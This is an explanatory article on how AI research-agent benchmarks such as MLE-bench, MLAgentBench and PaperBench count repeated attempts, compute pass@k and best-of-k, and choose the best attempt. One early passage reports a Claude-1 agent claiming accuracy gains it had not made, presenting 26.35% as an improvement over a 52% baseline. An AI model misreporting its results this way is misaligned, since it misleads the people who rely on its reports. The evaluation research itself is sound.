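# How AI research-agent benchmarks report repeated attempts: best-of-k scores from 2024 to 2026

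## The benchmarks and how they score an agent

AI research-agent benchmarks are sets of machine learning tasks that measure how much of a machine learning engineer's or scientist's work an AI system can do without help. The system being tested, called an agent, is a language model combined with software that lets it write files, run code and read the output. A typical task gives the agent a dataset, a goal (for example, to build a model that classifies images more accurately than an existing one) and limited computer time. Much of the interest in these benchmarks comes from AI safety policy, because if AI systems could do AI research, the field might move faster than people could manage. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) propose their benchmark, *MLE-bench*, as one measure for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

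Researchers usually run an agent several times on each task and publish one number, which may be the average or the best result. The two can differ widely.

### Why the same agent gets different scores

A language model produces text in small pieces and normally picks each piece partly at random, so two attempts at the same task soon diverge. Each step builds on the earlier ones, so an attempt that opens with a modest plan may end hours later with a good model, while one that opens with an over-ambitious rewrite of the code may end with a broken script. Any neural network the agent trains adds more randomness, since training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order.

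*Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) shows how widely repeated attempts at the same task can vary. Its agents repeatedly tried to improve a simple classifier by more than 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. With Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, 40% of the attempts got stuck debugging an overly complicated edit. In 20%, the agent claimed a gain it had not made; in one log, it presented 26.35% accuracy as an improvement, although the line above showed a baseline of about 52%. In a more successful attempt, the Claude-1 agent tried a higher learning rate, which made the classifier worse, then dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), which also didn't help. It then widened the network's layers and reached 64.31%, against a baseline of 52.53%.

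Marking can vary too. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) use a language model as the judge in *PaperBench*, and warn that it may mark the same work differently a second time.

### Average and best result

An attempt is one complete, independent run of an agent on one task. Many papers call it a run, and a "seed" usually means one attempt at every task in the benchmark. The scaffold is the program that prompts the language model, gives it tools and controls when it stops. The same model in a different scaffold is a different agent, and may get a very different score.

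Suppose an agent attempts a pass/fail task five times and passes once. Its mean score, the average over all attempts, is 20%, which estimates its chance of passing on another attempt. A best-of-k score is the score of the best of k attempts, so the agent's best-of-5 score is a pass.

For pass-or-fail tasks the usual form of best-of-k is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers often run more attempts than k and estimate pass@k from all of them. If n is the number of attempts they ran and c the number that succeeded, Chan and colleagues, following earlier work on code generation, compute for each task

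pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over the tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all failed. In the example n is 5 and c is 1. There are ten ways to choose three attempts out of five, and four of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/10, or 60%. The same five attempts give 20% for pass@1, 40% for pass@2, 80% for pass@4 and 100% for pass@5. The last of these is a crude estimate: there is only one way to choose all five attempts, so for a single task the formula can only give 0% or 100%.

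Best-of-k works the same way when the score is a number on a scale. Five attempts that score 10, 12, 15, 18 and 45 have a mean of 20 and a best-of-5 of 45. Best-of-3 is the average of the highest scores in the ten possible trios. The highest score is 45 in six trios, 18 in three and 15 in one, so best-of-3 is 33.9.

The mean score is more useful to someone who will run the agent only once. Best-of-k suits someone who can run k attempts and recognise the best one, though recognising it is often harder than running them.

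### What the agent does and what counts as success

MLAgentBench, from Stanford University, is the oldest of the benchmarks here. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) describes 13 tasks, from CIFAR-10 to BabyLM, a research challenge in training a language model on a small amount of text. The agent can read and edit files, run code and inspect the output. Most tasks in the 2023 version came with starter code that contained a simple baseline model. According to the project's code repository, *MLAgentBench*, an attempt succeeds if its result at the last step is more than 10% better than the baseline's average performance, so an agent that finds a good model halfway through and then breaks it fails. Where the 2023 starter code did not run by itself, Huang and colleagues compared the result with a trivial guess, such as 50% accuracy at sorting film reviews into positive and negative.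 The repository also reports the average improvement over the baseline among attempts that ended with a valid submission, so an attempt without one lowers the success rate but does not affect the average improvement.

MLE-bench, from OpenAI, takes its 75 tasks from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The agent gets the competition's description and data, starts from scratch and must submit a file of predictions within 24 hours. It can check at any time whether the file is valid, but the check returns no score. The predictions must come from a model separate from the agent, so that the agent cannot write down answers it remembers. Chan and colleagues also disqualify code that closely resembles a published Kaggle solution. They sort the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting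 model training time. The 22 that need under two hours form the "low complexity" group, which later papers often use alone as MLE-bench Lite.

Kaggle often does not release a competition's test data, even after the competition closes. In those cases Chan and colleagues set aside part of the public training data, normally 10%, as a new test set. They then compare the agent's score with the competition's private leaderboard. A competition may have both a public leaderboard, which shows teams' scores while the competition runs, and a private one, which uses different data and decides the final places. Chan and colleagues use the private one because they found that some entries had overfitted to the public one, meaning that they did better there than on new data.

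An attempt earns a medal if its score would have placed high enough on that leaderboard. The cut-offs are Kaggle's own and depend on how many teams took part:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 places |
| 250–999 | top 100 places | top 50 places | top 10 places, plus 1 for every 500 teams |
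| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 places, plus 1 for every 500 teams |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 200, silver the top 100 and gold the top 14. Kaggle does not give medals in every competition, but Chan and colleagues apply its medal cut-offs to all 75. Their main score is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn a medal of any colour. This reduces each attempt's numerical score to a pass or a fail.

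RE-Bench, from the research organisation METR, keeps the scale and compares agents with human experts. Starace and colleagues describe it as seven challenging, open-ended research engineering tasks. Most come with a scoring function, so the agent can measure how well it is doing while it works. According to *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), the tasks include speeding up a kernel (a small program for a graphics processor) in the Triton language and training GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, to answer questions. The experts came from AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from universities such as Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Jiang and colleagues plot an average score over the seven tasks, but they do not explain how RE-Bench puts a faster kernel and a better question-answering model on one scale. They mention a six-hour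 limit for the agent and 64 hours for the experts on the kernel task, but do not make clear whether either figure covers one attempt or several added together.

PaperBench, also from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can replicate published research. Its 20 tasks are papers chosen for a talk or a "spotlight" at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and has to write all the code for the experiments without looking at the authors' own code. The submission must include a script that runs everything. After the attempt ends, Starace and colleagues run that script on a fresh machine so that the agent cannot pass off hand-typed numbers as results.

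For each paper, Starace and colleagues wrote a marking rubric with one of its authors. The rubric is a tree with the whole replication at the top, the paper's main contributions below it, and narrow requirements at the bottom that the judge marks as met or not met. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these requirements in total. Each one covers whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. Each requirement has a weight, and the score at every level is the weighted average of the scores just below it. If a rubric had two branches with weights 3 and 1, and a submission met half of the first and all of the second, its score would be (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%. The agent never sees the rubric. Starace and colleagues set the score to 0 for attempts that used forbidden sources, and their main measure is the average score over all 20 papers. They also offer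 a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge marks only the code and nobody runs it.

AIDE is a scaffold from Weco AI that researchers have run on both MLE-bench and RE-Bench. It treats machine learning engineering as a search through possible programs. The language model first drafts several complete Python programs. AIDE runs each one, records its score, and stores it in a tree in which every branch is a revision of an earlier program. A fixed rule then has the model repair a program that crashed, up to a set number of tries, or otherwise make one change, usually to the best program so far. AIDE keeps the prompts short by giving the model a summary of earlier results instead of the full history. At the end, it submits the program that scored best on AIDE's own evaluation.

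Chan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in three scaffolds on MLE-bench. The medal rate was 8.7% in AIDE, compared with 4.4% and 0.8% in two general-purpose scaffolds, OpenHands and the one that came with MLAgentBench. The general-purpose scaffolds tended to end their attempts early, sometimes within minutes. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until the 24 hours were up or it had produced 500 programs.

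Jiang and colleagues also tested AIDE on 63 Kaggle competitions that they chose themselves. They give the most detail on 16 of these, which use tabular data (rows and columns). Their score is the percentage of human entrants that the agent beats. In a competition to predict bicycle rentals, AIDE placed 262nd out of 3,243, which gives a score of 91.92%. This measure is finer than a medal because a single attempt at one task gives a number between 0 and 100.

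The table gives the main figure that each benchmark or scaffold first became known for. RE-Bench's is the one that Jiang and colleagues report.

| Benchmark or scaffold | Tasks | Kind of score | Time limit per attempt | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | 13 machine learning tasks | Pass or fail: more than 10% better than the baseline | A cap on actions in the 2023 version: 50 with Claude-1, 30 with GPT-4 | 37.5% average success rate (Claude v3 Opus) |
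| MLE-bench | 75 Kaggle competitions | Pass or fail: any medal | 24 hours | 16.9% medal rate (o1-preview in AIDE) |
| RE-Bench | 7 open-ended research engineering tasks | Continuous | Jiang and colleagues mention six hours for the agent, possibly not for a single attempt | o1-preview in AIDE ahead of human experts within six hours, behind them later |
| PaperBench | 20 papers to replicate | Continuous: 0 to 100% of a weighted rubric | 12 hours in the main experiment; the benchmark's rules set no limit | 21.0% average replication score (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
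| AIDE, on Weco AI's own tasks | 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data | Continuous: percentage of human entrants beaten | Depends on the benchmark; 24 hours on MLE-bench | 51.38% of human entrants beaten, on average (GPT-4 Turbo) |

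## How many attempts each benchmark counted

Most researchers in this field run three attempts per task. They rarely explain why, but computing time is a likely reason, since a single attempt at all 75 MLE-bench competitions takes 1,800 GPU-hours. An average over thirty attempts estimates the same quantity as an average over three, only more precisely. But the best of thirty attempts will nearly always beat the best of three, so a best-of-k score is hard to interpret unless k is reported.

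### Attempts per task in the early benchmarks

Chan and colleagues ran three attempts per competition for most of the agents they tested on MLE-bench. They studied repeated attempts on two agents, both in AIDE, and ran 16 attempts per competition for o1-preview and 36 for GPT-4o. To check whether GPT-4o relied on remembered solutions, they also ran it ten times per competition with descriptions rewritten to leave out Kaggle's name and other clues. It scored 8.4% with these, about the same as the 8.5% it scored with the originals. The main medal rates average over all attempts, so they describe a single attempt however many they ran. The 16.9% for o1-preview comes from 1,200 attempts, and the 7.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 225.

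On PaperBench, Starace and colleagues ran each of six models three times per paper and averaged the replication scores. They give no reason for choosing three, though they estimate that a single 12-hour attempt by o1 costs about $400 in model fees. In the whole study, ten of 646 attempts used forbidden sources and scored zero. For the human baseline, Starace and colleagues collected three independent attempts at each of four papers, let only the best one continue after the first week, and used its score as the "expert" score. The human score is therefore a best-of-3, while the agent's score beside it is an average.

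Huang and colleagues ran more attempts in the 2023 version of MLAgentBench, with 25 for agents that used Claude-1 and eight for agents that used GPT-4, "to average out the evaluation metrics". With eight attempts at a task, the success rate can only change in steps of 12.5 percentage points, compared with four points for 25 attempts. They note that an attempt cost only a few dollars, but that the cost per success is that price divided by the success rate. The abstract of the 2024 version gives the best agent's average success rate, 37.5%, but not the number of attempts.

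Huang and colleagues report an average improvement beside the success rate. This average leaves out attempts without a valid submission, so it can favour an unreliable agent. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, improves on the baseline by 30% in four of them and breaks its code in the other six. Its average improvement is 30%, but the expected gain from a single run is only 12%. A more cautious agent that gained 20% every time would have a lower average improvement, even though it would be the better choice for most users. The difference in reliability would show in their success rates, which are 40% and 100%.

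RE-Bench's n and k remain unconfirmed. Starace and colleagues describe its tasks and scoring functions, and *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) mentions that RE-Bench plots scores over time, but neither paper gives the number of attempts.

### The pass@k estimator

The pass@k formula gives the right answer on average if the attempts are independent. If p is the agent's true chance of a medal on a single attempt at one competition, then k new attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The formula estimates the chance that at least one of them wins a medal, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

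If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, any set of k attempts has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures. An experiment with c successes in n attempts has C(n, k) such sets, of which C(n − c, k) contain only failures. Over many repeats of the experiment, the share of all-failure sets, C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), would average exactly (1 − p)^k. Subtracting this share from 1 gives the formula that Chan and colleagues use.

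If an agent wins two medals in 16 attempts at a competition and k is 8, there are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the attempts, and 3,003 of them include only failures. The estimated chance of at least one medal in eight attempts is therefore 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 0.77. Equivalently, a set of eight misses both medals only if both are among the eight attempts left out, which has a probability of 8/16 × 7/15, or 0.23.

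A more obvious method is to use the observed success rate, c/n, in place of p. In this example c/n is 1/8, which gives 1 − (7/8)^8 ≈ 0.66. This is equivalent to drawing eight times from the 16 attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn more than once.

The obvious method comes out too low on average. Suppose the agent's true chance of a medal is 1/8 per attempt, so that its true pass@8 is 0.66. Across many sets of 16 attempts, the obvious method averages 0.57, because unlucky sets pull the estimate down further than lucky sets push it up. The formula with combinations averages 0.66, the true value. It gives 0 after no medals, 0.5 after one, 0.77 after two and 0.9 after three, so each individual estimate is too low or too high. It can be far off for a single competition, and it works much better as an average over 75.

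Chan and colleagues show pass@k only for k between 1 and n/2 and do not explain the limit. They probably chose it because the estimate depends more on a few lucky attempts as k approaches n. If an agent wins one medal in n attempts, the formula gives k/n, so one medal in 16 attempts becomes a 50% chance at k = 8, 94% at k = 15 and 100% at k = 16. Larger sets of attempts also overlap more. Sixteen attempts can be split into two separate sets of eight, but any two sets of nine must share at least two attempts.

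Under this limit, Chan and colleagues could report pass@k up to k = 8 for o1-preview and k = 18 for GPT-4o. Their other agents had three attempts each, which allows only k = 1, so those agents have a mean score and no pass@k curve.

### What extra attempts did to MLE-bench scores

Chan and colleagues give a practical reason for using pass@k in their slides for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. When a task has an automatic measure of quality, as Kaggle competitions do, a user can run many attempts and keep the best one. The table compares their results with what the same agents would have achieved if every competition had been equally hard for them.

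| Agent, in AIDE | Medal rate at k = 1 | Medal rate at larger k | At larger k, if all competitions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 16.9% | 34.1% (k = 8) | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 17.0% (k = 6) | 42% |

GPT-4o did as well with six attempts as o1-preview did with one. With one attempt, o1-preview won a medal in about a sixth of competitions, and with eight it won a medal in about a third, so either figure is accurate if it is reported with its number of attempts, k.

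The right-hand column comes from the simple formula. If o1-preview had a 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, at least one of eight attempts would win a medal with probability 1 − 0.831^8, or about 77%. That would mean medals in about 58 of the 75 competitions, while the published 34.1% corresponds to about 26. An agent that always won medals in the same 13 competitions and never in any others would gain nothing from extra attempts, and its pass@8 would be about 17%. The published 34.1% is much closer to 17% than to 77%.

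A rough estimate of how uneven the competitions were assumes that an agent has the same chance of a medal in some competitions and no chance in the rest. The two published figures for o1-preview then imply a chance of about 49% in about 26 competitions, and those for GPT-4o imply about 50% in about 13. Under this assumption, o1-preview leads because it can win medals in about twice as many competitions, with similar odds in each. The assumption is too simple, because it implies that neither agent would improve much after six attempts, whereas Chan and colleagues found that both improved consistently as k increased. Some competitions must offer a small chance of a medal that shows up only over many attempts.

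The difficulty labels in MLE-bench explain only part of this unevenness. o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of attempts at low-complexity competitions, 8.8% at medium and 10.0% at high. If all competitions with the same label had been equally hard, its pass@8 would have been about 66%, nearly twice the actual figure. Most of the variation is therefore between competitions with the same label. The labels estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, and an agent's strengths can be quite different. The type of problem seems to matter a lot. Chan and colleagues break the results down into 19 categories, and o1-preview won no medals in eight of them, including object detection and image segmentation, in 16 attempts per competition. In image regression (predicting a number from a picture), it won medals in 60% of attempts. GPT-4o won no medals in 11 categories, even with 36 attempts per competition.

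Later agents score higher, but their medals are still concentrated in the easier tasks. *MARS* (2026), a paper on a research agent of that name, reports that another agent, R&D-Agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, won medals in 68.2% of attempts at the low-complexity competitions and 21.1% at the medium ones. *MLE-World* (2026) compares several versions of an agent on 17 MLE-bench tasks, with three attempts each. No version won a medal on any of nine tasks, and a single task produced 17 of the 31 gold medals. Repeating that easy task more times would not separate the versions, because nearly all of them win it anyway.

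As the number of attempts k grows, a best-of-k score (pass@k) approaches the share of tasks the agent has any chance of solving. It depends less and less on whether that chance is 90% or 20%.

### Reporting conventions in 2026

Papers from 2026 mostly keep to three attempts but print different figures from them.

*ScienceFlow* (2026), which describes another research agent, reports in its main table the average medal rate over three attempts at each MLE-bench competition. An appendix marks the 54 of 75 competitions (72%) in which at least one attempt won a medal, and labels these marks as descriptive and distinct from the main result. The 72% is a pass@3 estimated from only three attempts per competition, so k equals n and the estimate is as crude as it can be.

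*Pro² Agent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 76.0% on the same 75 competitions, or 57 medals, from one attempt at each with a 48-hour budget. *ScienceFlow* reports 54 medals from the best of three attempts, so the real difference between the agents is probably larger than three medals, although the time budgets may explain some of it. A single attempt doesn't show how much the result would change on a second try. Pro² Agent's lead over the next system in its comparison is 5.3 points, or four competitions.

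FML-bench, a set of 18 machine learning research tasks, uses a plain average. Zou and colleagues ran six agents three times on every task, for a total of 324 attempts, all with the language model GPT-5.4. They score an attempt by how far it improves on the starting code, and count any result below the starting code as zero. Some of the averages come from very uneven attempts. On gCastle, a task about inferring cause and effect from data, the second version of an agent called The AI Scientist averaged 0.066, with a spread of 0.114 between attempts. Since scores cannot be negative, two of its three attempts must have scored zero and the third about 0.2. An agent called AIRA averaged 0.145 on the same task, more than twice as high, with a spread of only 0.045. None of its attempts can have scored much above 0.2, so a best-of-3 table would have shown the two agents as roughly equal.

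*DataSense-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports both the average and the maximum score from three attempts per task. Agents choose training data for a small language model, and the benchmark measures how well the model performs after training on it. The researchers found that the same agent could use quite different methods to choose data each time, which is a good reason not to rely on one attempt. If an agent still had no valid submission after one retry, they gave the attempt the untrained model's score and included it in the average.

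The table gives both the average and the best attempt, which sometimes rank models differently. On a test of using software tools, GPT-6 Astra had a slightly higher average than Kimi K3 (36.49% against 36.29%), but Kimi K3 had the better best attempt (36.92% against 36.75%). On a test of solving problems at a computer's command line, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a higher average than GPT-6 Astra (12.07% against 11.95%) but a lower best attempt (12.98% against 14.18%).

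The maximum can also mislead when agents are compared with a baseline. On the command-line test, training on randomly chosen data gave an average score of 11.55%. Two of the ten agents averaged less than that, but all ten beat it with their best attempts. Claude Fable 5, for example, averaged 11.00% and had a best of 12.14%. Random selection would also have a higher best than its average, so a fair comparison uses the same measure for both.

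Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also report two figures, Avg@3 and Best@3, in *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. Their system, MLE-Ideator, pairs a model that writes code with a second model, the ideator, that suggests what to try next. They ran each system three times on 51 MLE-bench tasks and scaled every score from 0 (the worst human entry) to 100 (the best). The table shows the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the code.

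| Ideator | Avg@3 | Best@3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B after extra training | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.5 | 60.9 |

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues state in their abstract that the extra training improved the small model by 11.5% and that it then surpassed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 11.5% is the gain in Best@3, from 56.6 to 63.1, while the gain in Avg@3 is 9.8%. The trained model beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2.2 points on Best@3 but is 0.1 points behind on Avg@3. It wins on both measures when Qwen3-8B writes the code, so the claim does not depend entirely on Best@3. But someone who runs the stronger combination once has no reason to expect a better result from the small model.

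Another of their experiments suggests how much chance can affect a best-of-3 score. They replaced the ideator with a fixed reply saying it had no suggestions. On 22 easier tasks, Avg@3 fell from 69.7 to 68.7 and Best@3 rose from 72.0 to 72.8. A useless reply probably does not improve an agent, so differences of about a point in either score are best ignored.

Avg@3 is also higher than an ordinary average would be, because Zhang and colleagues leave out attempts without a valid submission and give a task zero only if all three attempts fail. The average improvement in MLAgentBench also leaves out such attempts. If one attempt scores 80 and the other two fail, both Avg@3 and Best@3 are 80. Counting the failures as zero would make the average 26.7. An agent that often fails therefore loses little on either measure, and the gap between Avg@3 and Best@3 understates how much its attempts vary.

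The next table lists the number of attempts and the figures for each study.

| Study | Attempts per task (n) | Figures given |
|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench, 2023 version (Huang and colleagues) | 25 with Claude-1, 8 with GPT-4 | Success rate over all attempts; average improvement over valid ones |
| MLE-bench (Chan and colleagues) | 3 for most agents, 16 for o1-preview, 36 for GPT-4o | Mean; pass@k for o1-preview and GPT-4o |
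| PaperBench (Starace and colleagues) | 3 | Mean for agents, best-of-3 for people |
| MLE-Ideator (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 | Mean of valid attempts; best-of-3 |
| *MARS* | 3 | Mean |
| FML-bench (Zou and colleagues) | 3 | Mean |
| *ScienceFlow* | 3 | Mean; best-of-3 in an appendix |
| DataSense-Bench (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 | Mean and maximum |
| *MLE-World* | 3 | Mean percentile among human entrants; medal rates for comparison |
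| *Pro² Agent* | 1 | Single result for each time budget |

One more paper is hard to fit into this table because its k counts experiments within a search. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) had agents run a series of experiments on how to select training data, design rewards or order the examples. Their system keeps the experiment that scores best during the search, then tests it on separate data. They warn that a strong final result may come from "best-of-many sampling" and be weak evidence that the agents can learn from their own experiments. Their main results may also be the best of several searches. For selecting mathematics data, they report an average final score of 54.44% on the test used during the search, while both of the selected strategies in their main table score 56.67%.

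The headline gain is 13.34 points on Pass@32 for the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, from 33.33% with randomly chosen data to 46.67%. Pass@32 is the share of questions that the trained model answers correctly at least once in 32 tries, so k counts the model's answers, not the agent's own attempts. The choice of k still has a large effect. On the same questions, the average score of a single answer rose by only 3.75 points, from 11.15% to 14.90%. On questions from another mathematics contest, the same strategy raised the pass@k score from 30.00% to 36.67%, while the average score of a single answer fell from 7.40% to 6.67%.

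## How the best attempt is chosen

A best-of-k score also depends on how the best attempt is chosen. Oracle selection uses the hidden test score, which is also the score researchers report. Validation selection uses a score available during the work, such as accuracy on data kept out of training, and researchers then report the chosen attempt's hidden test score. An agent can also submit whichever version of its work it considers best.

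Suppose three attempts score 84%, 83% and 81% on validation data, and 79%, 82% and 80% on the hidden test. Under oracle selection, the reported score is 82%, from the second attempt. Under validation selection, it is 79%, from the first attempt, which is below the average test score of all three.

Someone who runs an agent on a new problem has no hidden test score, so oracle selection gives an upper limit on what they can expect. An agent's own judgement can be a much worse guide than either score. The Claude-1 agent that reported a large drop in accuracy as an improvement would have kept the wrong version of its code.

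### Who picks the winner in pass@k

Pass@k on MLE-bench uses oracle selection, because only the hidden test score and the private leaderboard determine which attempts count as successes. If one of eight attempts would have won a medal, the competition counts as a success, even if a user could not have known which of the eight files to submit.

Chan and colleagues report 34.1% for o1-preview with eight attempts, a score a user would get by always choosing the best one. Picking one of the eight at random would give 16.9%, the same as a single attempt. The gain from extra attempts depends entirely on the choice, and the published figures don't show how well anyone could choose without the test scores.

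Entrants in a real Kaggle competition can often submit up to five times a day and use their public leaderboard scores to help choose their best attempt, which is a form of validation selection. On MLE-bench, the agent can only check whether its submission is valid.

A user who only threw away invalid files would get part of the benefit of running several attempts. With AIDE, 82.8% of o1-preview's attempts and 54.9% of GPT-4o's produced a valid file. Since 8.7% of all GPT-4o attempts won a medal, about 16% of the valid ones did.

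### How AIDE chooses among its own programs

AIDE also selects within each attempt, writing many programs and submitting the one that scored best on its own evaluation. Jiang and colleagues describe the fixed rule it follows. The model first writes drafts until there are enough. After that, if a program has crashed and has repair tries left, the model gets the error message and debugs it. Otherwise it makes exactly one change to a working program, such as swapping the optimiser, so that the next score shows the effect of that change.

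AIDE selects programs by a validation score, which depends heavily on the language model. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt AIDE at Meta, and their paper, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describes the score as the average from five-fold cross-validation. Each program splits the training data into five parts, trains five times with a different part left out each time, and averages the results on the parts left out. The language model writes this validation code as part of each program, so the way of measuring can change from one program to the next. In the Meta version, another language model, GPT-4o, then reads the score from the program's printed output. AIDE's selection therefore relies partly on the agent's own judgement about how to test its programs.

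On MLE-bench, the k in pass@k counts attempts, not programs. In each attempt, AIDE can produce up to 500 programs and submits the one with the best validation score. The pass@8 figure for o1-preview takes the best of eight such submissions by test score.

Most of the programs are revisions of earlier ones, so these are not 500 independent tries, and many attempts never get near the limit. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an agent running one experiment at a time can test only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on tasks that need a lot of computing.

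Their own paper uses K differently. It includes a "Best-of-K" system in which eight workers, each with its own graphics processor, write solutions from scratch and keep no memory from one solution to the next. K is the number of solutions they finish in the time allowed, so it varies by task. The system then chooses the solution that scores best on a hidden validation set. Its results are comparable to pass@1 on MLE-bench because it makes this choice within one attempt and without test scores.

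The Best-of-K system, whose attempts are unconnected, had an average percentile rank (its position among human entrants, where 100 is first place) of 64.0 after 24 hours and 65.2 after 72 hours. The full AIRA2 agent, whose workers build on each other's programs, reached 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours.

### When more programs make the choice worse

Taking the highest of many validation scores favours programs that were lucky on the validation data. If 500 programs were all exactly 80% accurate and each was tested on its own random sample of 1,000 examples, chance alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The best of ten would typically score about 82%, and the best of 500 about 84%, but any of them would still get about 80% on the hidden test. The effect is smaller when programs share validation data, because their scores then tend to rise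 and fall together.

Chan and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave GPT-4o in AIDE 100 hours per competition instead of 24, with a limit of 5,000 programs. Every hour, they saved the program AIDE rated best and scored it on the hidden test. The medal rate was 11.8% after 100 hours, compared with 8.7% in the standard 24-hour experiment, but the number of medals sometimes fell along the way. They attributed the drops to AIDE's imperfect selection of its best program. With oracle selection the number could never fall, because a program that had earned a medal would stay in the tree.

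Toledo and colleagues found a similar pattern within the normal 24 hours. They ran AIDE 20 times on each of the 22 low-complexity MLE-bench competitions. The medal rate implied by AIDE's validation scores kept rising, while the rate on the hidden test levelled off and then fell slightly.

### What the hidden score is worth within an attempt

To measure how much imperfect selection lowers scores, Toledo and colleagues compared AIDE with three agents of their own. The first was greedy, like AIDE, and always worked on the best-scoring program so far. The second used Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes returns to branches that look less promising. The third used an evolutionary method that can combine two programs into one. All four used DeepSeek R1, an open language model.

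Each agent normally uses validation scores both to guide the search and to pick the program it submits. Keeping the search the same but picking the final program by test score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. That is larger than the main advance Toledo and colleagues report, in which better prompts and better search raised the best medal rate by about eight points, from 39.6% to 47.7%.

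They also tried using test scores throughout the search, as some MLE-bench leaderboard entries did. This raised the Monte Carlo tree search agent's score by 9.4 points over its normal version and the evolutionary agent's by 12.4. Using test scores only to pick the final program gave these two agents the entire gain. The greedy agents gained more (15 points for the Meta agent and 16.6 for AIDE), and the final choice accounted for over 60% of that. In most cases, then, the search had already produced a better program than the one the agent submitted.

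One remedy they tested was to take the three programs with the highest validation scores and report whichever did best on the hidden test, which improved performance by about 10%. Validation scores are informative, since they rank good programs near the top. But this remedy still uses the hidden test to choose among the three, so it only helps a user who can submit several answers and have all of them marked.

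The 9 to 13 points probably overstate what a better validation method could recover. Test scores also depend partly on luck, so an oracle choosing among hundreds of programs will sometimes pick one that happened to suit the test set, which a method that cannot see the test scores could not do reliably.

Toledo and colleagues describe the gap as overfitting, in which the search gradually adapts to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier study, tested this and came to a different explanation. They ran AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions, three times each, with and without a stricter way of scoring programs. In the strict version, they split the labelled data once, at the start. The agent trained on 80% of it. They used a hidden 10% to score programs during the search and another hidden 10% to choose the final program. A separate process did all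 the scoring, so the agent never reported its own results.

| Scoring method | Average percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each program measures itself | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed hidden data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The reported gains are 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than these figures imply. Only part of each gain comes from choosing the final program better, because the new scores also guided the search.

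With fixed hidden data, the oracle's lead shrank to about four percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72 hours. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 9 to 13 points in the earlier study, which used medal rates instead of percentile ranks.

Comparing the two hidden sets gives evidence against overfitting. When the final program was picked by the same scores that guided the search, results kept improving over time and were almost as good as when it was picked by scores on the untouched 10%. If the agent had been overfitting to the search data, the results should have worsened. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier agents suffered mainly from noise, such as lucky data splits and faulty scoring code. In one kind of failure, a bug gave a program a perfect validation score whatever the data, and the search stalled because no other program could beat it.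 They add that real overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing time.

### Choosing between finished attempts

The Meta experiments concern the choice between programs within one attempt. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured the choice between finished attempts, which is what a best-of-k score normally describes. They repeated a single task many times. The agent has to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. It can train on 100,000 flights from 2005 and check its progress on an evaluation set of 100,000 flights from 2006. The final score comes from a holdout of one million other 2006 flights that no agent sees.

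The score is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The starting program scores 0.7148.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka paired three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open language models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times, for 312 attempts. They worked out what a user would get by running k attempts, discarding any that broke the task's rules, and keeping the one with the best score on the evaluation set. The table shows that attempt's holdout score.

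| Attempts (k) | Median | Gain in median over one attempt | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | – | 0.7220 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.0081 | 0.7355 | 0.7641 |
| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.0114 | 0.7409 | 0.7645 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.0136 | 0.7460 | 0.7663 |

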